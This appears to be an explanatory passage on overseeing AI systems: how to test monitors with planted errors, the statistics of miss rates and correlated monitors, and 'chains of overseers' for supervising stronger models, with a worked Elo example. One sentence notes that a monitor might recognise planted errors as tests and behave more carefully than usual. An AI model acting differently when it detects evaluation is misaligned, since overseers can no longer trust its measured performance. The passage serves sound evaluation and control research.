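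A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If a monitor catches all n planted errors, its true miss rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 14% after 20 planted errors, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. The test also needs unaltered outputs that people have checked carefully, so the team can count false alarms.

The formula is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant errors that are easy to think of, such as a wrong sign, whereas the refund fault depends on two files. Real faults that were discovered later make better tests. Maddila and colleagues similarly tested Meta's tool on faults from past reviews and found that its top findings missed most of them. A capable monitor might also recognise a planted error as a test and check more carefully than usual, so the altered outputs have to look ordinary.

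A team can also use planted errors to test whether a second monitor helps, by counting how many of them both monitors miss. If each monitor misses 10% of errors, the two together miss 1% when their misses are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same ones. Two copies of one model are more likely than two different models to miss the same errors.

The people on the team still have to invent realistic errors, keep them secret, review the alarms and decide how many misses they can accept. They can also give some of the planted errors to the human reviewers, which makes faults less rare for the reviewers and lets them learn what they missed. Both changes helped people in the experiments on attention.

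### Chains of overseers

A monitor strong enough to follow an agent's work may be too strong for people to check. One proposal is a chain in which people oversee a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model oversees a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how often such chains would succeed. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they used four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a task about hidden backdoors in code, and war games. For a given gap in ability, chains based on debate succeeded most often, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

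They measured the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If two players differ by 400 points, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger. An example with invented numbers shows how such an estimate works. Suppose checking is easier than deceiving, and this gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points. The model to be overseen is 400 points stronger than the people at the start of the chain, and one failure anywhere ruins the result:

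| Links in the chain | Gap at each link | Success at each link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 points | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 points | 88% | 37% |

Smaller steps make each link less likely to fail, but they also add more links. If the model is 800 points stronger than the people, the best chain has four links and succeeds only 33% of the time.

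The result depends heavily on the assumptions that a single rating predicts success at every level, that people fit on the same scale as models, and that failures at different links are independent. If every model in the chain shares a blind spot, adding links won't remove it. Recchia and colleagues caution that more capable judges may have won the debate game more often simply because they knew more of the answers, since the questions stayed equally hard throughout.
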